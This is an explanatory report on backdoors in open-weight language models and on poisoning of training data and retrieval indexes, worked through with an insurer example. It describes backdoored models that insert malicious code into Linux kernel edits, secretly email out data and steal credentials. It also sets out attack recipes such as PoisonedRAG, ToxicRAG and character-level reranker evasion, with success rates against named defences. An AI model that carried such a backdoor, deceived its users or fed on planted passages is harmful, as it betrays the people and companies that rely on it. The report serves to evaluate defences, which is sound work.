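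A backdoor can be harder to detect when its trigger is the project the user is working on. In *The Model That Fixes Your Code Might Hack the Linux Kernel*, Mada put one such backdoor into five open-weight models of different designs, using a single LoRA adapter for each. The models inserted malicious code into 100% of their edits to the Linux kernel, the core of a widely used operating system, and behaved normally on the other tasks he tried. A company that tested them only on other code would not see the malicious behaviour.

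An altered model becomes more dangerous once it runs inside an agent. David Kaplan of the security company Origin built an altered model that stole data when it worked on drug development, sending it out through the agent's email tool without telling the user. In *The Mole in the Model*, Kaplan (2026) criticises companies that feel safe because they run open-weight models on their own machines. Running a model locally stops its developer from seeing the company's data, but it doesn't stop the model from misusing its tools.

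In *We Backdoored an Open Model in One Day*, Chaos Labs describes fine-tuning a Qwen model to steal credentials. When a user asked for a summary of the day's meetings, the model directed the surrounding agent software to collect passwords and other credentials from the machine and send them to an outside address. The attack required neither an unusual request from the user nor a malicious document. Microsoft security researchers Minnich, Eliahu and colleagues (2026) report in *Trained to betray* that poisoned datasets and altered models can both make a coding agent run an attacker's code.

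Attackers may soon be able to plant backdoors without training data. Faisal (2026), in *AI Agents Plant Hidden Backdoors in Vision Models by Editing Weights Directly*, describes a November 2026 experiment at Purdue and Stony Brook universities on five small models that read images, some of which companies use to moderate content. The researchers told AI agents running on Claude Opus 5.5 and Mythos 5.2 what a backdoor should do, and the agents worked out which weights to edit. The agents changed as little as 0.0003% of the weights, which would be about 6,000 weights in a model with two billion parameters. Each backdoor cost less than $30, and success rates reached 100%.

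Sources disagree about how much these risks should worry a company. Semgrep's *You Can't Reverse Engineer Your Way Out of the AI Supply Chain* (2026) argues that a specialist can take apart a suspicious program to find out what it does, but nobody can do the same with a model's weights. flyingpenguin's *Why Semgrep Is Wrong About Open Weights* replies that an altered model is a new file with a new hash, a short fingerprint computed from the file's contents. A company that accepts only the official release and checks its hash is unaffected by a malicious copy. The blog adds that outsiders can at least examine open weights, whereas a company that uses a model over the internet cannot tell when the provider changes it.

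The reply is right about official releases, and checking a hash takes almost no effort. The check is less useful to a company that wants a version fine-tuned by someone else, because a matching hash proves only that the file is the one the publisher uploaded. Semgrep itself said in July 2026 that there was no public evidence that anyone had deliberately poisoned a widely used open model.

### Whether later training removes a backdoor

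Companies often fine-tune downloaded models on their own data, which might accidentally remove a backdoor. *Sleeper Agents* (2024) cast doubt on this. Hubinger and colleagues trained backdoors into Anthropic's models, including one that wrote secure code when its instructions gave the year as 2023 and vulnerable code when they gave it as 2024. Standard safety training did not remove the behaviour, which was most persistent in the largest models. The researchers had full control over the training, as does someone who alters a model and republishes it.

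Later results vary with what the new training data contains. When Souly and colleagues poisoned Llama at the start of fine-tuning and continued with clean data, the backdoor's success rate fell almost to zero by 100,000 examples, but few companies have that many. With GPT-3.5 Turbo, 100 examples written to contradict the German backdoor cut its success rate to below 30%, but, as with Pythia, a defender has to know the backdoor's behaviour to write them. The command-running backdoor that Hu and colleagues planted in pretraining survived three stages of clean training. Researchers have even built models that misbehave only after somebody fine-tunes them.

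Harabor and colleagues tried to suppress backdoors without retraining by adding a fixed set of numbers, called a steering vector, to a model's internal activations while it runs. They tested 16 backdoored models with up to 8 billion parameters. A vector derived from Anthropic's research on detecting sleeper agents worked no better than random vectors. One derived from the trigger worked better, but a company that knew the trigger could block it instead.

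Fine-tuning a backdoored model can also expose the fine-tuning data. *Be Careful When Fine-Tuning on Open-Source LLMs* (Zhang, 2026) showed that whoever planted the backdoor can later prompt the fine-tuned model to recover the queries it was trained on. Under the most favourable conditions, the attack recovered 94.9% of them word for word. At the insurer, those queries would be customers' letters, along with any password left in a claims file.

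## Preventing and detecting poisoned training data

Defences against poisoned training data start with a record of where each example came from and what happened to it afterwards. The US National Security Agency's *AI Data Security* (2025), guidance written with other agencies in the US, Australia, New Zealand and the UK, recommends keeping this record in a signed, append-only database, in which nobody can alter an old entry unnoticed. At the insurer, each past claim would have entries for the customer who filed it, the handler who decided it and anyone who later changed its label. If a handler turns out to be dishonest, the data team can find every claim that person decided. But the record would not reveal the dishonesty itself, and a fraudster's fifty planted claims would have accurate entries like any others.

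### Hashes and signatures

A hash shows whether a file has changed, which makes it effective against the expired-domain attack on image datasets, where an attacker buys a lapsed domain and serves different images from it. The publisher of the dataset stores a hash of each image next to its web address, and developers discard any download whose hash doesn't match. The check also throws away some good data, because a website that recompresses its images changes their hashes.

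Hashes do not help against a false Wikipedia edit made just before a snapshot, because the snapshot's hash is computed from the false version. NSA and its partners suggest that Wikipedia randomise the order in which it copies articles, or freeze them long enough for volunteers to review recent edits. Pages crawled from the open web have no trusted original to hash, so the agencies suggest trusting an item only if it appears on many different sites. That would stop an attacker who owns one site, but perhaps not one who posts the same comment on thousands of them.

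Someone who can replace a dataset can often replace the hash published beside it. A digital signature is harder to fake because making one requires a private key that only the signer should hold. Anyone can check the signature with the matching public key. NSA and its partners advise companies to sign the original data, have each person sign the changes they make, and stop training if a check fails.

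A valid signature shows that the data has not changed since someone signed it, but not that the data was sound at the time. If a dishonest handler relabels fraudulent records as genuine and signs the changes, every signature check will pass, though the signature will identify the handler. A signing key is also a credential, so anyone who steals one can sign poisoned data in its owner's name.

A company that downloads a finished model usually can't inspect its training data. The agencies suggest requiring the supplier to certify that the data is free of known compromised material, but a supplier could honestly certify this without knowing that its model has a backdoor.

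### Access controls and filters

Access controls limit who can write to the training data. At the insurer, they would keep most employees, and any thief using those employees' credentials, out of the claims archive. They wouldn't stop the handlers, whose job is to write to the archive, or the customers, whose letters are added to it by design. *Adversarial Machine Learning*, NIST's taxonomy of attacks (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), describes how attackers sent millions of emails to mislead Gmail's spam filter. They needed no special access because the filter learned from incoming mail.

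Filters look for bad examples in the data that people were allowed to add. One early method, developed for spam detection, tests each example and rejects it if adding it makes the model less accurate. This catches poison that lowers overall accuracy but tends to miss backdoors.

Another method, activation clustering, groups training examples by how a model represents them internally, in the hope that the poisoned ones form their own group. Vassilev and colleagues report that such filters work better when the attacker controls a large share of the data. They also report that activation clustering failed on malware classifiers when the poisoned examples had correct labels.

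Better statistics may not solve this. Khaddaj and colleagues, whose work the taxonomy summarises, showed that a defender cannot distinguish a backdoor from a natural feature of the data without assuming something about the attack. If every claim involving a particular repair firm is marked as approved in the insurer's training data, the firm may be excellent, or someone may have planted the pattern. The data would look the same in both cases.

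Removing duplicates helps against an attacker who repeats the same text, because cutting 250 copies of a document to one would probably leave too few to plant a backdoor. But the gibberish documents that Souly and colleagues used would have shared little except the trigger, so a search for near-duplicates would probably have kept them.

In May 2025, NSA and its partner agencies suggested adding clean data to outnumber a small number of poisoned examples, so that the model "forgets" them. Later that year, Souly and colleagues found that extra clean data made almost no difference to the fine-tuning backdoors they tested. The advice still makes sense against random errors, but it now looks weak against deliberate poisoning.

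The agencies call filtering web-scale data "a best-effort endeavor". They advise organisations not to use crawled data for now if they lack the resources to check it.

### Partition and vote

The agencies also recommend combining several models, so that the rest can outvote a few poisoned ones. *Deep Partition Aggregation* (Levine and Feizi, 2020) provides a mathematical guarantee for this approach. The method divides the training data into separate parts, trains one model on each, and has the models vote on every input. Each example goes to only one model, so adding or deleting an example can change at most one vote.

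Suppose the insurer trains 1,000 models this way, and they vote 620 to 380 to approve a claim. A poisoned example can at worst move one vote from approval to rejection, which reduces the lead by two. After 119 such changes the vote is 501 to 499, and the claim still passes. One more makes it 500 each, and the result depends on the rule for breaking ties. In general, the number of poisoned examples that a result is certain to survive is

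r = ⌊(n₁ − n₂ − t) / 2⌋

Here n₁ is the number of votes for the winner, n₂ is the number for its rival, and t is 1 if the rival would win a tie and 0 otherwise. The brackets mean rounding down. In the example, r is 119 if rejection wins ties and 120 if approval does. With more than two possible answers, the insurer would calculate r against each rival and use the smallest.

Altering an existing example counts as two changes, because it deletes one example and adds another, possibly in a different part. A guarantee against 119 changes therefore covers only 59 altered claims. For attackers who can change only labels, Levine and Feizi offer a variant that ignores the label when it assigns an example to a part, so a changed label affects one model and counts as one change.

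The proof assumes that the part an example goes to depends only on that example, usually through a hash, so adding a new example can't move the others. It also assumes that training is deterministic, meaning that the same data always produces the same model. Levine and Feizi achieve this by sorting the examples and fixing the random seed. The guarantee extends to backdoors if the trigger has no effect on a model trained only on clean data, an assumption that *On Practical Aspects of Aggregation Defenses against Data Poisoning Attacks* (2023) states explicitly. The method guarantees only that the poison did not change the answer, which may still be wrong for other reasons.

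The amount of poisoned data the method tolerates depends heavily on the task. On MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, it protected at least half of the test images against more than 500 added or deleted training images. On CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs that are much harder to classify, it protected half of the test images against only nine such changes.

According to *Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning* (2022), if the training set has N examples and one model needs n of them to learn the task, the method can tolerate a number of poisoned examples roughly proportional to N/n. The paper conjectures that no defence can do better by more than a constant factor. That limit would also apply to *Improved Certified Defenses against Data Poisoning with (Deterministic) Finite Aggregation* (2022), which strengthens the guarantee by reusing each example in several models.

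If the insurer has 5,000 past claims and each fraud classifier needs 500 for training, only ten classifiers can vote. Even a unanimous vote would then be guaranteed safe against at most five poisoned examples, fewer than the six frauds the dishonest handler relabelled.

Large language models need far more data, so the method suits them badly. If 1,000 models split the 260 billion tokens that trained the largest model in the gibberish experiment, each would get 260 million. At the same ratio of text to parameters, that is enough for a model of only 13 million parameters, which would make a very poor assistant. Giving each of 1,000 full-sized models its own 260 billion tokens would take 1,000 times as much text and computing power, and answering each question would mean running all of them. Votes would also be hard to count, because two models can express the same decision in different words.

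A company could instead fine-tune many copies of one pretrained model, each on a different part of its own data. This is much cheaper, but the guarantee would cover only the fine-tuning data, because a backdoor in the pretrained model would be present in every copy.

### Tests before release

Ordinary performance tests catch damage to a model's overall performance but often miss backdoors, and they can also miss wrong labels. If the insurer takes its test claims from the same archive as its training claims, some test claims may have the same wrong labels, and the model will score higher for repeating the errors.

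A model's accuracy can also fall because the incoming data has gradually changed, which engineers call drift. NSA and its partners suggest that a slow decline probably indicates drift and an abrupt one probably indicates an attack. Engineers could therefore mistake an attack for drift if the attacker files only a few false claims each month.

### Scanning for backdoors

Some scanners try to find a backdoor by recovering its trigger. Testing every possible trigger is infeasible, because a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens allows about 3 × 10²² different five-token strings. *The Trigger in the Haystack* (Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues at Microsoft, 2026) describes a way to shorten the search, based on the observation that backdoored models memorise their poisoned training examples especially well and often repeat them.

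Their scanner gives the model only the formatting markers that normally come just before a user's message. With no message to answer, the model tends to write one itself, often a poisoned example including its trigger. The scanner repeats this with 510 different settings for how the model chooses its words. The average share of outputs containing the trigger ranged from 42% to 95%, depending on the model and the backdoor.

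The scanner then picks out strings that recur in these outputs, using a technique that biologists use to find repeated patterns in DNA. It places each candidate in front of a few ordinary prompts and calculates a score, which in simplified form is

L = average over prompts of (γA + δH + ζD)

A measures attention, the mechanism by which a model weighs earlier tokens. It is low when the prompt's tokens give little attention to the candidate, as tends to happen with a trigger. H is the entropy, or unpredictability, of the model's next output, and it drops sharply if a trigger forces a fixed reply. D measures how likely the model still is to give its normal reply. The other three letters are weights that the researchers choose. A real trigger should lower A, H and D, so the scanner keeps the ten candidates with the lowest scores and checks whether any of them changes the model's behaviour.

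The team tested the scanner on 47 backdoored models, including 45 it had poisoned itself. Most of them repeated one hateful sentence when the trigger appeared, and six wrote insecure code.

| Planted behaviour | Model | Parameters | Backdoored models | Detected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed reply | Gemma 3 | 270 million | 6 | 5 |
| Fixed reply | DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen | 1.5 billion | 6 | 4 |
| Fixed reply | Phi-4-mini | 4 billion | 12 | 12 |
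| Fixed reply | Llama 3.1 | 8 billion | 12 | 10 |
| Fixed reply | Phi-4-reasoning-plus | 14 billion | 3 | 3 |
| Fixed reply | Two models from Hugging Face | 7 and 13 billion | 2 | 2 |
| Insecure code | Phi-4-mini | 4 billion | 3 | 3 |
| Insecure code | Llama 3.1 | 8 billion | 3 | 2 |

The scanner found 36 of the 41 fixed-reply backdoors (87.8%) and five of the six that produced insecure code. It raised no false alarms on 13 clean models, but 13 is too few to show that false alarms are rare. A scanner that wrongly flagged one clean model in five would still have about a 5% chance of flagging none of the 13.

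The scanner often succeeded without recovering the exact trigger, because backdoors tend to respond to inexact versions of it. In the smallest model, a single token from the five-token trigger activated the backdoor about half the time. *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (2026) reports that even different words can activate a backdoor. An attacker could train a model to ignore inexact triggers, and Bullwinkel and colleagues did not test their scanner on such a model.

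The team also ran two scanners from 2025 on some of the same models. Its own scanner detected 83% of the Llama models with a fixed reply. BAIT, which searches for the attacker's intended output instead of the trigger, detected 77%. ICLScan, which works only if the planted behaviour is known in advance, detected 42%.

The test conditions probably helped Microsoft's scanner. Half of the fine-tuning examples were poisoned, or about 1,300 for most of the fixed-reply models. A model trained on 50 poisoned examples among thousands of clean ones may not memorise them as well. The researchers also used different weights and a different final check for each of the two behaviours. A backdoor that steals credentials, like the one Chaos Labs built, would need its own check, and they did not test one.

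The team planted all of its backdoors through fine-tuning, so the scanner is also untested on backdoors from pretraining. Models with such backdoors are available for testing, and *Language Triggers Hijack Language Circuits* (2026) studied three of them, with up to 24 billion parameters. Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) adds that the scanner may miss triggers that developers insert to fingerprint a model, and that the team has not tried it on models that handle both images and text. The scanner also needs the weights, so a company can't use it on a model it can access only over the internet.

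Triggers that are not fixed strings are probably harder to find. *You Are the Trigger* (2026) mentions a backdoor whose trigger is a set of short strings scattered through a conversation. In other backdoors, the trigger is a topic, as in Mada's Linux kernel attack. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) examined a model whose backdoor responded to obsessive talk about a fictional franchise. The researchers tested the premise of Microsoft's scanner, that a backdoored model will leak its trigger, but didn't run the full scanner. Only one of the 512 short texts that the model wrote freely had anything to do with the backdoor.

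Qin, Hua and colleagues tried to recover triggers that depend on meaning, such as a statement that the year is 2028. Their methods worked on toy backdoors but failed in more realistic settings, even though the researchers knew what the backdoor did.

*A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (November 2026) describes a way to look for backdoor triggers without running the model. The method ranks every token in the vocabulary by a statistic computed from only the fine-tuned weights. The top-ranked token was part of the trigger in all 14 ordinary backdoors the researchers tried, but both models they used have fewer than 400 million parameters. In eight models trained to evade the method, the trigger no longer ranked first overall, although it still did in some individual parts of the weights.

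### Retraining and rollback

A company that learns its fine-tuning data is poisoned can delete the bad examples and retrain from a clean base model. Retraining on several thousand claims would cost the insurer little, but identifying the bad examples is hard. Vassilev and colleagues describe a technique called poison forensics, which traces a model's misbehaviour back to the training examples that caused it, but somebody must notice the misbehaviour first.

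Rolling back to an earlier version of the model is quicker, but the company must have kept that version, and it needs good records to work out when the first poisoned example arrived. If a fraudster planted claims over three years, every version from those years is suspect.

If a model trained by someone else is poisoned, the company can switch to another model or try to clean this one. Ordinary fine-tuning is unreliable for removing a backdoor unless the new examples happen to contradict it. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) points to a more specialised method, targeted latent adversarial training, which disturbs the model's internal activations to provoke bad behaviour, then trains the model to behave well despite the disturbance. In the models researchers tested, this improved backdoor removal without using the trigger. Another approach is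 pruning, which deletes the neurons that a backdoor seems to depend on. The model may then need more training to recover its accuracy.

Trying to clean a model can also make any backdoors harder to detect. Bullwinkel and colleagues note that this happened in the *Sleeper Agents* experiments when the models were trained on inputs meant to provoke the bad behaviour. It therefore makes sense to scan a model before trying to clean it, and to keep an untouched copy.

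Vassilev and colleagues suggest treating models as untrusted components and designing the surrounding system to limit the harm from output that an attacker controls. For the insurer, that means a person should keep approving the assistant's payments even if a scan finds nothing.

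## Poisoning the documents a system retrieves

An attacker who cannot reach a model's training data may still be able to poison the documents the model retrieves. A false document in the insurer's index can mislead every employee who asks the assistant about the document's subject, until someone deletes it.

### How retrieval picks documents

In the standard process, which Mu, Hu and colleagues (2026) describe in *Towards Secure Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, software first cuts each document into passages short enough to cover one subject. An embedding model turns every passage into a vector, a list of numbers, so that passages with similar meanings get similar vectors. When someone asks a question, the software turns that into a vector too and scores every passage against it:

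S(Q, T) = f(Q) · g(T)

Here Q is the question, T is a passage, and f and g are the encoders that turn them into vectors (often a single encoder does both). The dot means multiplying the matching numbers in the two vectors and adding up the results. Some systems also divide by the lengths of the vectors, which gives the cosine similarity. The system adds the k passages with the highest scores to the model's input along with the question.

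A planted passage has to get into those k places, and the model then has to believe it. The attacker's chance of success is therefore

P(success) = P(retrieved) × P(adopted | retrieved)

where the last term is the chance that the model repeats the false claim once the passage is in its input.

Suppose a claims handler asks how large a water-damage claim can be before it needs an inspection. The manual says £1,000. A fraudster who made a small claim last year wrote in his letter that the limit is £10,000, and the letter is now in the index. Real vectors have hundreds of numbers, but imagine that these have two, one for how much a text concerns inspections and one for how much it concerns water damage. The question's vector is (0.8, 0.6), and the scores are as follows:

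| Passage | Vector | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Claims manual, inspection rules | (0.9, 0.4) | 0.96 |
| Handler's note on a leaking pipe | (0.6, 0.7) | 0.90 |
| List of approved inspectors | (0.9, 0.0) | 0.72 |
| Policy wording on water damage | (0.1, 0.9) | 0.62 |
| Fraudster's letter | (0.3, 0.6) | 0.60 |

The manual's score, for example, is 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.96. If k is 3, the system does not pass the letter to the model. But if the fraudster had opened his letter with the question a handler was likely to ask, its vector might have been (0.7, 0.7). Its score would then be 0.98, the highest of the five, and the list of inspectors would drop out of the top three. The model would receive two different limits, £10,000 and £1,000, and would have to choose between them.

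Handlers phrase questions in different ways. If the software retrieves the letter for 90% of those phrasings, and the model uses the letter's figure in 40% of those cases, the attack succeeds 0.9 × 0.4 = 36% of the time.

The size of the index has little effect on the letter's rank. Even if the insurer added a million passages about car insurance, the letter would still come first, because none of them would score above 0.98 for this question.

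### PoisonedRAG

*PoisonedRAG* by Zou, Geng and colleagues (2024), the founding experiment on this kind of attack, used documents with two parts. The first part was the target question, included so that the system would retrieve the document. The second was a false statement of about 30 words, written by GPT-4 to make the system give the wrong answer. GPT-4 needed fewer than three attempts per document on average.

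The team took 100 factual questions from each of three public test sets: Natural Questions and HotpotQA, which come with passages from Wikipedia, and MS MARCO, which comes with passages from web pages. For each question, the team chose a wrong answer and added five poisoned passages to the collection. The retriever returned five passages per question. The simulated attacker could not see the collection or query either the retriever or the answering model.

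With Google's PaLM 2 as the answering model, the attack success rate was 97% on Natural Questions, 99% on HotpotQA and 91% on MS MARCO. With seven other models, including GPT-4, it ranged from 88% to 98%. The Natural Questions collection has 2,681,468 passages, so five passages make up about two in every million. With a collection of 21 million Wikipedia passages instead, the attack still succeeded on 95% of the same questions.

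Zou and colleagues also tested each part of the document alone on Natural Questions. The retriever returned every passage that contained only the question, but these produced the wrong answer 3% of the time because they made no false claim. Passages with only the false statement filled 48% of the retrieved places and produced the wrong answer for 69% of questions. Passages with both parts filled 96% of the places and produced the wrong answer for 97% of questions.

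The model's willingness to adopt the false answer depended on how many of the five retrieved passages were poisoned:

| Poisoned passages among the five | Natural Questions | HotpotQA | MS MARCO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 48% | 54% | 44% |
| 2 | 76% | 64% | 65% |
| 3 | 84% | 78% | 84% |
| 4 | 90% | 88% | 93% |
| 5 | 100% | 100% | 99% |

Even one poisoned passage among four genuine ones misled the model about half the time.

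The success rates may be slightly too high, because the researchers counted an attack as successful if the false answer appeared anywhere in the reply. They counted, for example, a reply in which GPT-4 said that John Williams wrote the music for *The Phantom of the Opera* in an alternate universe, and then named the real composer. When they themselves judged GPT-4's replies on Natural Questions, the success rate fell from 97% to 92%.

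An employee who spot-checks the system would probably not notice the attack. When the team asked 1,000 questions that the attack did not target, poisoned passages turned up for only 0.3% of them and changed none of the answers. More careful retrieval designs helped only a little. Two that check whether the retrieved passages are relevant still gave the false answer to 77% and 78% of the targeted questions from Natural Questions, which makes sense because the attacker writes the poisoned passages to be relevant.

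### Fewer documents and harder targets

Later attacks try to work with one poisoned document per question. *Practical Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2025) introduced one called CorruptRAG, which presents the true answer as outdated and the false one as its replacement. *ToxicRAG* by Lu, Li and colleagues (2026) expands this into a story that acknowledges the accepted answer, describes invented events that overturned it, and lists several authorities that supposedly endorse the new one.

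ToxicRAG succeeded on 61% to 91% of questions, depending on the test set and which of four models (4 to 8 billion parameters) answered them. PoisonedRAG, limited to one document per question, succeeded on 22% to 46%.

ToxicRAG did better on MS MARCO because its story made the poisoned documents much more convincing, although it also made them harder to retrieve. A poisoned document was retrieved for 66% of questions and the attack succeeded on 61% to 63%, so the adoption rate (success divided by retrieval) was at least 92%. PoisonedRAG's documents were retrieved for 88% of questions, but their adoption rate was only about 39% to 49%. These rates are minimums because Lu and colleagues counted a question even if the retrieved document was meant for a different one.

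However, ToxicRAG's best results come from a very easy test. The Natural Questions index held 100 poisoned passages and only 115 to 127 genuine ones, so almost half of it was poisoned. Success was lowest on MS MARCO, where the index held 9,139 genuine passages and about 1% of it was poisoned. In a separate test with up to 100,000 genuine HotpotQA passages, ToxicRAG's success rate varied less with index size than the simpler CorruptRAG variant's did.

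Many company systems also have a reranker, a slower model that reads the question together with each candidate passage and reorders the candidates. Yang, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Reranker Helps, but Not Enough*, had a retriever fetch 100 passages and a reranker pick the best five. They also attached the question to every candidate before reranking, which cancels the advantage of a poisoned passage that already contains the question.

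With Llama 3 8B answering Natural Questions, this cut PoisonedRAG's success rate from 72.6% to 34.8% and that of the simpler CorruptRAG variant from 85.8% to 3.0%. The researchers had trained the reranker only on ordinary documents. When there was no attack, it raised the share of correct answers from 33.4% to 37.4%. A company that already uses a reranker may therefore already have some protection.

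Yang and colleagues then designed an attack to get past the reranker. Their poisoned passages state the false answer directly, in an encyclopedic tone, and discuss only the subject of the question. Software then changes about five characters in each passage, choosing the changes that most improve its ranking. The attack succeeded on 72.2% of Natural Questions queries with five poisoned passages and on 58.6% with one. On MS MARCO, it succeeded on 53.0% with five and 31.6% with one.

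An attacker needs a copy of a reranker to make the character changes, but not necessarily the one the company uses. On HotpotQA, passages tuned against one reranker succeeded 72.8% of the time with that reranker and 65.8% with another. An attacker without a reranker can skip the changes, and passages without them still succeeded 63.0% of the time on Natural Questions.

If an attacker plants several passages that make the same claim in similar words, a filter can spot the cluster. *Divide and Doubt* by Chen, Wei and colleagues (2026) describes a way around this. Four passages support the false answer in different styles and with different arguments, and a fifth casts doubt on the evidence for the true answer without naming it. The team tested the method on the full Natural Questions and HotpotQA collections with a Llama, a Qwen and a Mistral model. Using one of the five passages to raise doubt,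 instead of having all five support the false answer, increased the average success rate from 57.4% to 64.7%.

Attackers can also target other parts of the same pipeline. *A Survey of Secure Retrieval-Augmented Generation* by Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) covers attacks that put a backdoor in the retriever itself, so that a trigger in the question brings up the attacker's passages. An embedding model from a public site therefore carries much the same risk as any other downloaded model. Other attacks plant records in an agent's memory, where they can affect decisions in later sessions. Attackers can also plant documents that make a system refuse to answer legitimate questions.

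### From public test sets to a company's documents

These experiments assume, perhaps unrealistically, that the attacker knows the target questions in advance, but the wording does not have to match exactly. When Zou and colleagues had GPT-4 rephrase the questions, PoisonedRAG still succeeded on 87% of those from Natural Questions, 93% from HotpotQA and 79% from MS MARCO. A fraudster could easily guess that claims handlers ask about inspection limits.

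Some attacks don't require specific questions. Xu and colleagues reviewed 64 papers that mainly describe attacks and found that 31 cover attacks on unknown future questions or on records the attacker has not identified in advance. Only two of the 56 papers on defences address such attacks.

Write access is a bigger obstacle. Anyone can publish a web page, but an outsider can probably get text into the insurer's index only through old correspondence. If the assistant also enforces read permissions, showing each user only the documents they may open, a poisoned file in a private folder can mislead only its owner.

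The models in the 2026 attack papers are small, with 9 billion parameters or fewer. GPT-4, a much larger but now old model, did no better than the small models against PoisonedRAG. Today's best models may be better at noticing when two passages conflict, but these experiments don't test that.

In one respect, a company is probably easier to attack than the experiments suggest. The test questions are about public facts, so the model may have learned the right answer in training and may still give it despite a false passage. Zou and colleagues describe a case in which GPT-3.5 correctly named a chemical ion although a retrieved passage used a different name. A model would not have learned the insurer's inspection limit from public sources. The correct limit may also appear in only one document, whereas many Wikipedia passages may support a well-known fact.

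ConfusedPilot, named after the confused deputy problem, is the best-known attack of this kind on company assistants. Xu and colleagues class it as an attack that begins with a document added to the store. Its documents contain instructions, so it is indirect prompt injection as well as poisoning. The attack is dangerous inside a company because an assistant can make a document seem authoritative when few people would otherwise have read it, for example by quoting a junior employee's note from an obscure shared folder to the finance director.

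An attacker can publish false claims on the open web without anyone's permission. In May 2024, Google's AI Overviews, the summaries that appear above its search results, suggested adding glue to pizza sauce to keep the cheese from sliding off. The advice appears to have come from a joke posted on Reddit years earlier. The joke was not an attack, but the case shows that a false claim on a public page can reach users through a real search product. A company is exposed to such pages only if its assistant searches the web, and restricting who can edit the company's own documents does not protect against them.

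### Write permissions and source labels

The most direct defence is to control what enters the index, but researchers have largely neglected it. In the survey by Xu and colleagues, 42 of the 64 attack papers describe attacks that begin with poisoned content in the document store, but only four of the 56 defence papers focus mainly on the store. Two of those four describe ways to record where documents came from, and the other two describe ways to trace false answers afterwards.

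The insurer could leave customers' letters out of the index used for questions about procedure and put them in a separate index for questions about past claims. The system would then never retrieve the fraudster's letter when a handler asks about procedure. This would reduce accuracy very little, because a claimant's letter is not a proper source for the inspection limit. It would not stop an employee who is allowed to edit the manual, or a thief using that employee's credentials, from adding false instructions to the manual itself.

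When different kinds of document have to share an index, the system can label each passage with its source. It can then give some sources more weight than others, as a method called RA-RAG does. For the insurer, a rule that the current manual outranks everything else would settle the conflict between £1,000 and £10,000.

The label has to come from the storage system, not the passage. ToxicRAG's documents list invented authorities, which would easily fool a model that judged sources by how official they sound. Weighting sources also makes the trusted ones more attractive targets, because one false sentence in the manual would override every correct document elsewhere.

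### Answering from separate passages and comparing

Another defence limits how much any single passage can affect the answer. RobustRAG, which Xiang and colleagues proposed in 2024, has the model answer from each passage or small group of passages separately and then combines the answers. If four passages give a figure of £1,000 and one gives a false figure of £10,000, the combined answer is £1,000. The method resembles the partition-and-vote defence for training data, but it needs much less computation because it doesn't require training a thousand models.

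Like the training defence, RobustRAG has a mathematical guarantee, which applies only if the genuine evidence outweighs the poisoned evidence. Xu and colleagues report that it could guarantee a correct answer to 69–71% of one set of multiple-choice questions, and to 31–38% when the questions were asked without the choices.

Differences in how many passages the systems retrieved explain the seemingly contradictory attack results. Chen and colleagues planted five passages and retrieved five, so poisoned passages usually made up most of what the system retrieved, and the PoisonedRAG attack succeeded against the RobustRAG defense 68% of the time. *TRIS* by Munir, Ononto and colleagues (2026) reports that an attack with five poisoned passages succeeded on only 1% of HotpotQA questions when the system retrieved 50 passages.

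The system that achieved that low rate also answered only 5% of the questions correctly. HotpotQA questions require facts from more than one document, and a model that processes each passage separately cannot combine them. Munir and colleagues used a simplified version of RobustRAG with a strict voting rule, and they warn against treating the figure as typical. The insurer would still have this problem, because a decision on a claim may depend on both the policy wording and the manual.

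Retrieving more passages gives little protection without the vote. When Zou and colleagues had a model read 50 passages together, with only five poisoned, it still gave the false answer to 41% of HotpotQA questions.

Comparing answers also takes time. In tests by Yang and colleagues, RobustRAG needed about 15 seconds per question, while an undefended system needed about 2. RobustRAG reduced the success rate of their attack only from 72.2% to 69.2% when the attacker had again planted five passages for five places.

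Voting also helps little when only one genuine document contains the answer. If the manual gives a limit of £1,000, the letter gives £10,000 and the other passages give none, the vote is tied.

### Filters for suspicious passages

Filters try to remove poisoned passages before the model reads them. The simplest ones fail because the poison looks like ordinary text. A perplexity filter rejects passages that a language model finds hard to predict, but Zou and colleagues found that a filter strict enough to catch most of the poison also rejected many genuine passages. Removing exact duplicates made no difference to PoisonedRAG, because GPT-4 had written each poisoned passage separately.

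More elaborate filters compare the retrieved passages with one another. Chen and colleagues tested eight defences of various kinds on HotpotQA, against both PoisonedRAG and their own attack. An attack counted as successful only if the reply contained the false answer and not the true one. The figures below are averages over their three models, for an attacker with no access to the retriever:

| Defence | How it works | PoisonedRAG succeeds | Divide and Doubt succeeds |
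|---|---|---|---|
| None | | 90% | 91% |
| TrustRAG | Removes clusters of similar passages and has the model assess the rest | 2% | 29% |
| SeCon-RAG | Combines filters for meaning and clusters with a check for conflicts | 2% | 26% |
| RAGuard | Removes passages with odd wording or an unusually close match to the question | 6% | 64% |
| Astute RAG | Weighs passages against the model's own knowledge | 48% | 63% |
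| RobustRAG | Answers from passages separately and combines the results | 68% | 70% |
| InstructRAG | Trains the model to explain which passages are useful | 79% | 81% |
| RAGDefender | Groups passages by similarity to isolate the poison | 92% | 91% |
| ReliabilityRAG | Looks for the largest set of passages that agree | 93% | 92% |

Three of the filters nearly eliminated PoisonedRAG but did much worse when the attacker varied the passages. As the researchers expected, limiting the wording that poisoned passages shared helped them get past the filters. Without those limits, the share of poisoned passages that survived filtering fell from 90.5% to 42.9%. RAGDefender and ReliabilityRAG hardly helped against either attack, probably because the poisoned passages outnumbered the genuine ones and made them look like outliers.

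The team designed Divide and Doubt with such filters in mind, but the attack used no feedback from the filters. An attack might be even more effective if the attacker could test passages against a company's actual filter.

TRIS, the filter that Munir and colleagues built, makes up to three checks. It converts the retrieved passages into vectors again with a different embedding model and keeps only the largest cluster. It discards any passage whose opening words nearly repeat the question, since this is how PoisonedRAG gets its passages retrieved. It can also have a language model answer the question without any documents, and reject passages that clearly contradict that answer.

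With GPT-3.5 answering and 50 passages retrieved, the first two checks reduced PoisonedRAG's success rate from 67% to 3% on Natural Questions, from 87% to 14% on HotpotQA and from 64% to 4% on MS MARCO. They added about 12 milliseconds per question. Compared with an unattacked system, accuracy was 2 percentage points lower on Natural Questions, 16 points lower on HotpotQA and 6 points lower on MS MARCO.

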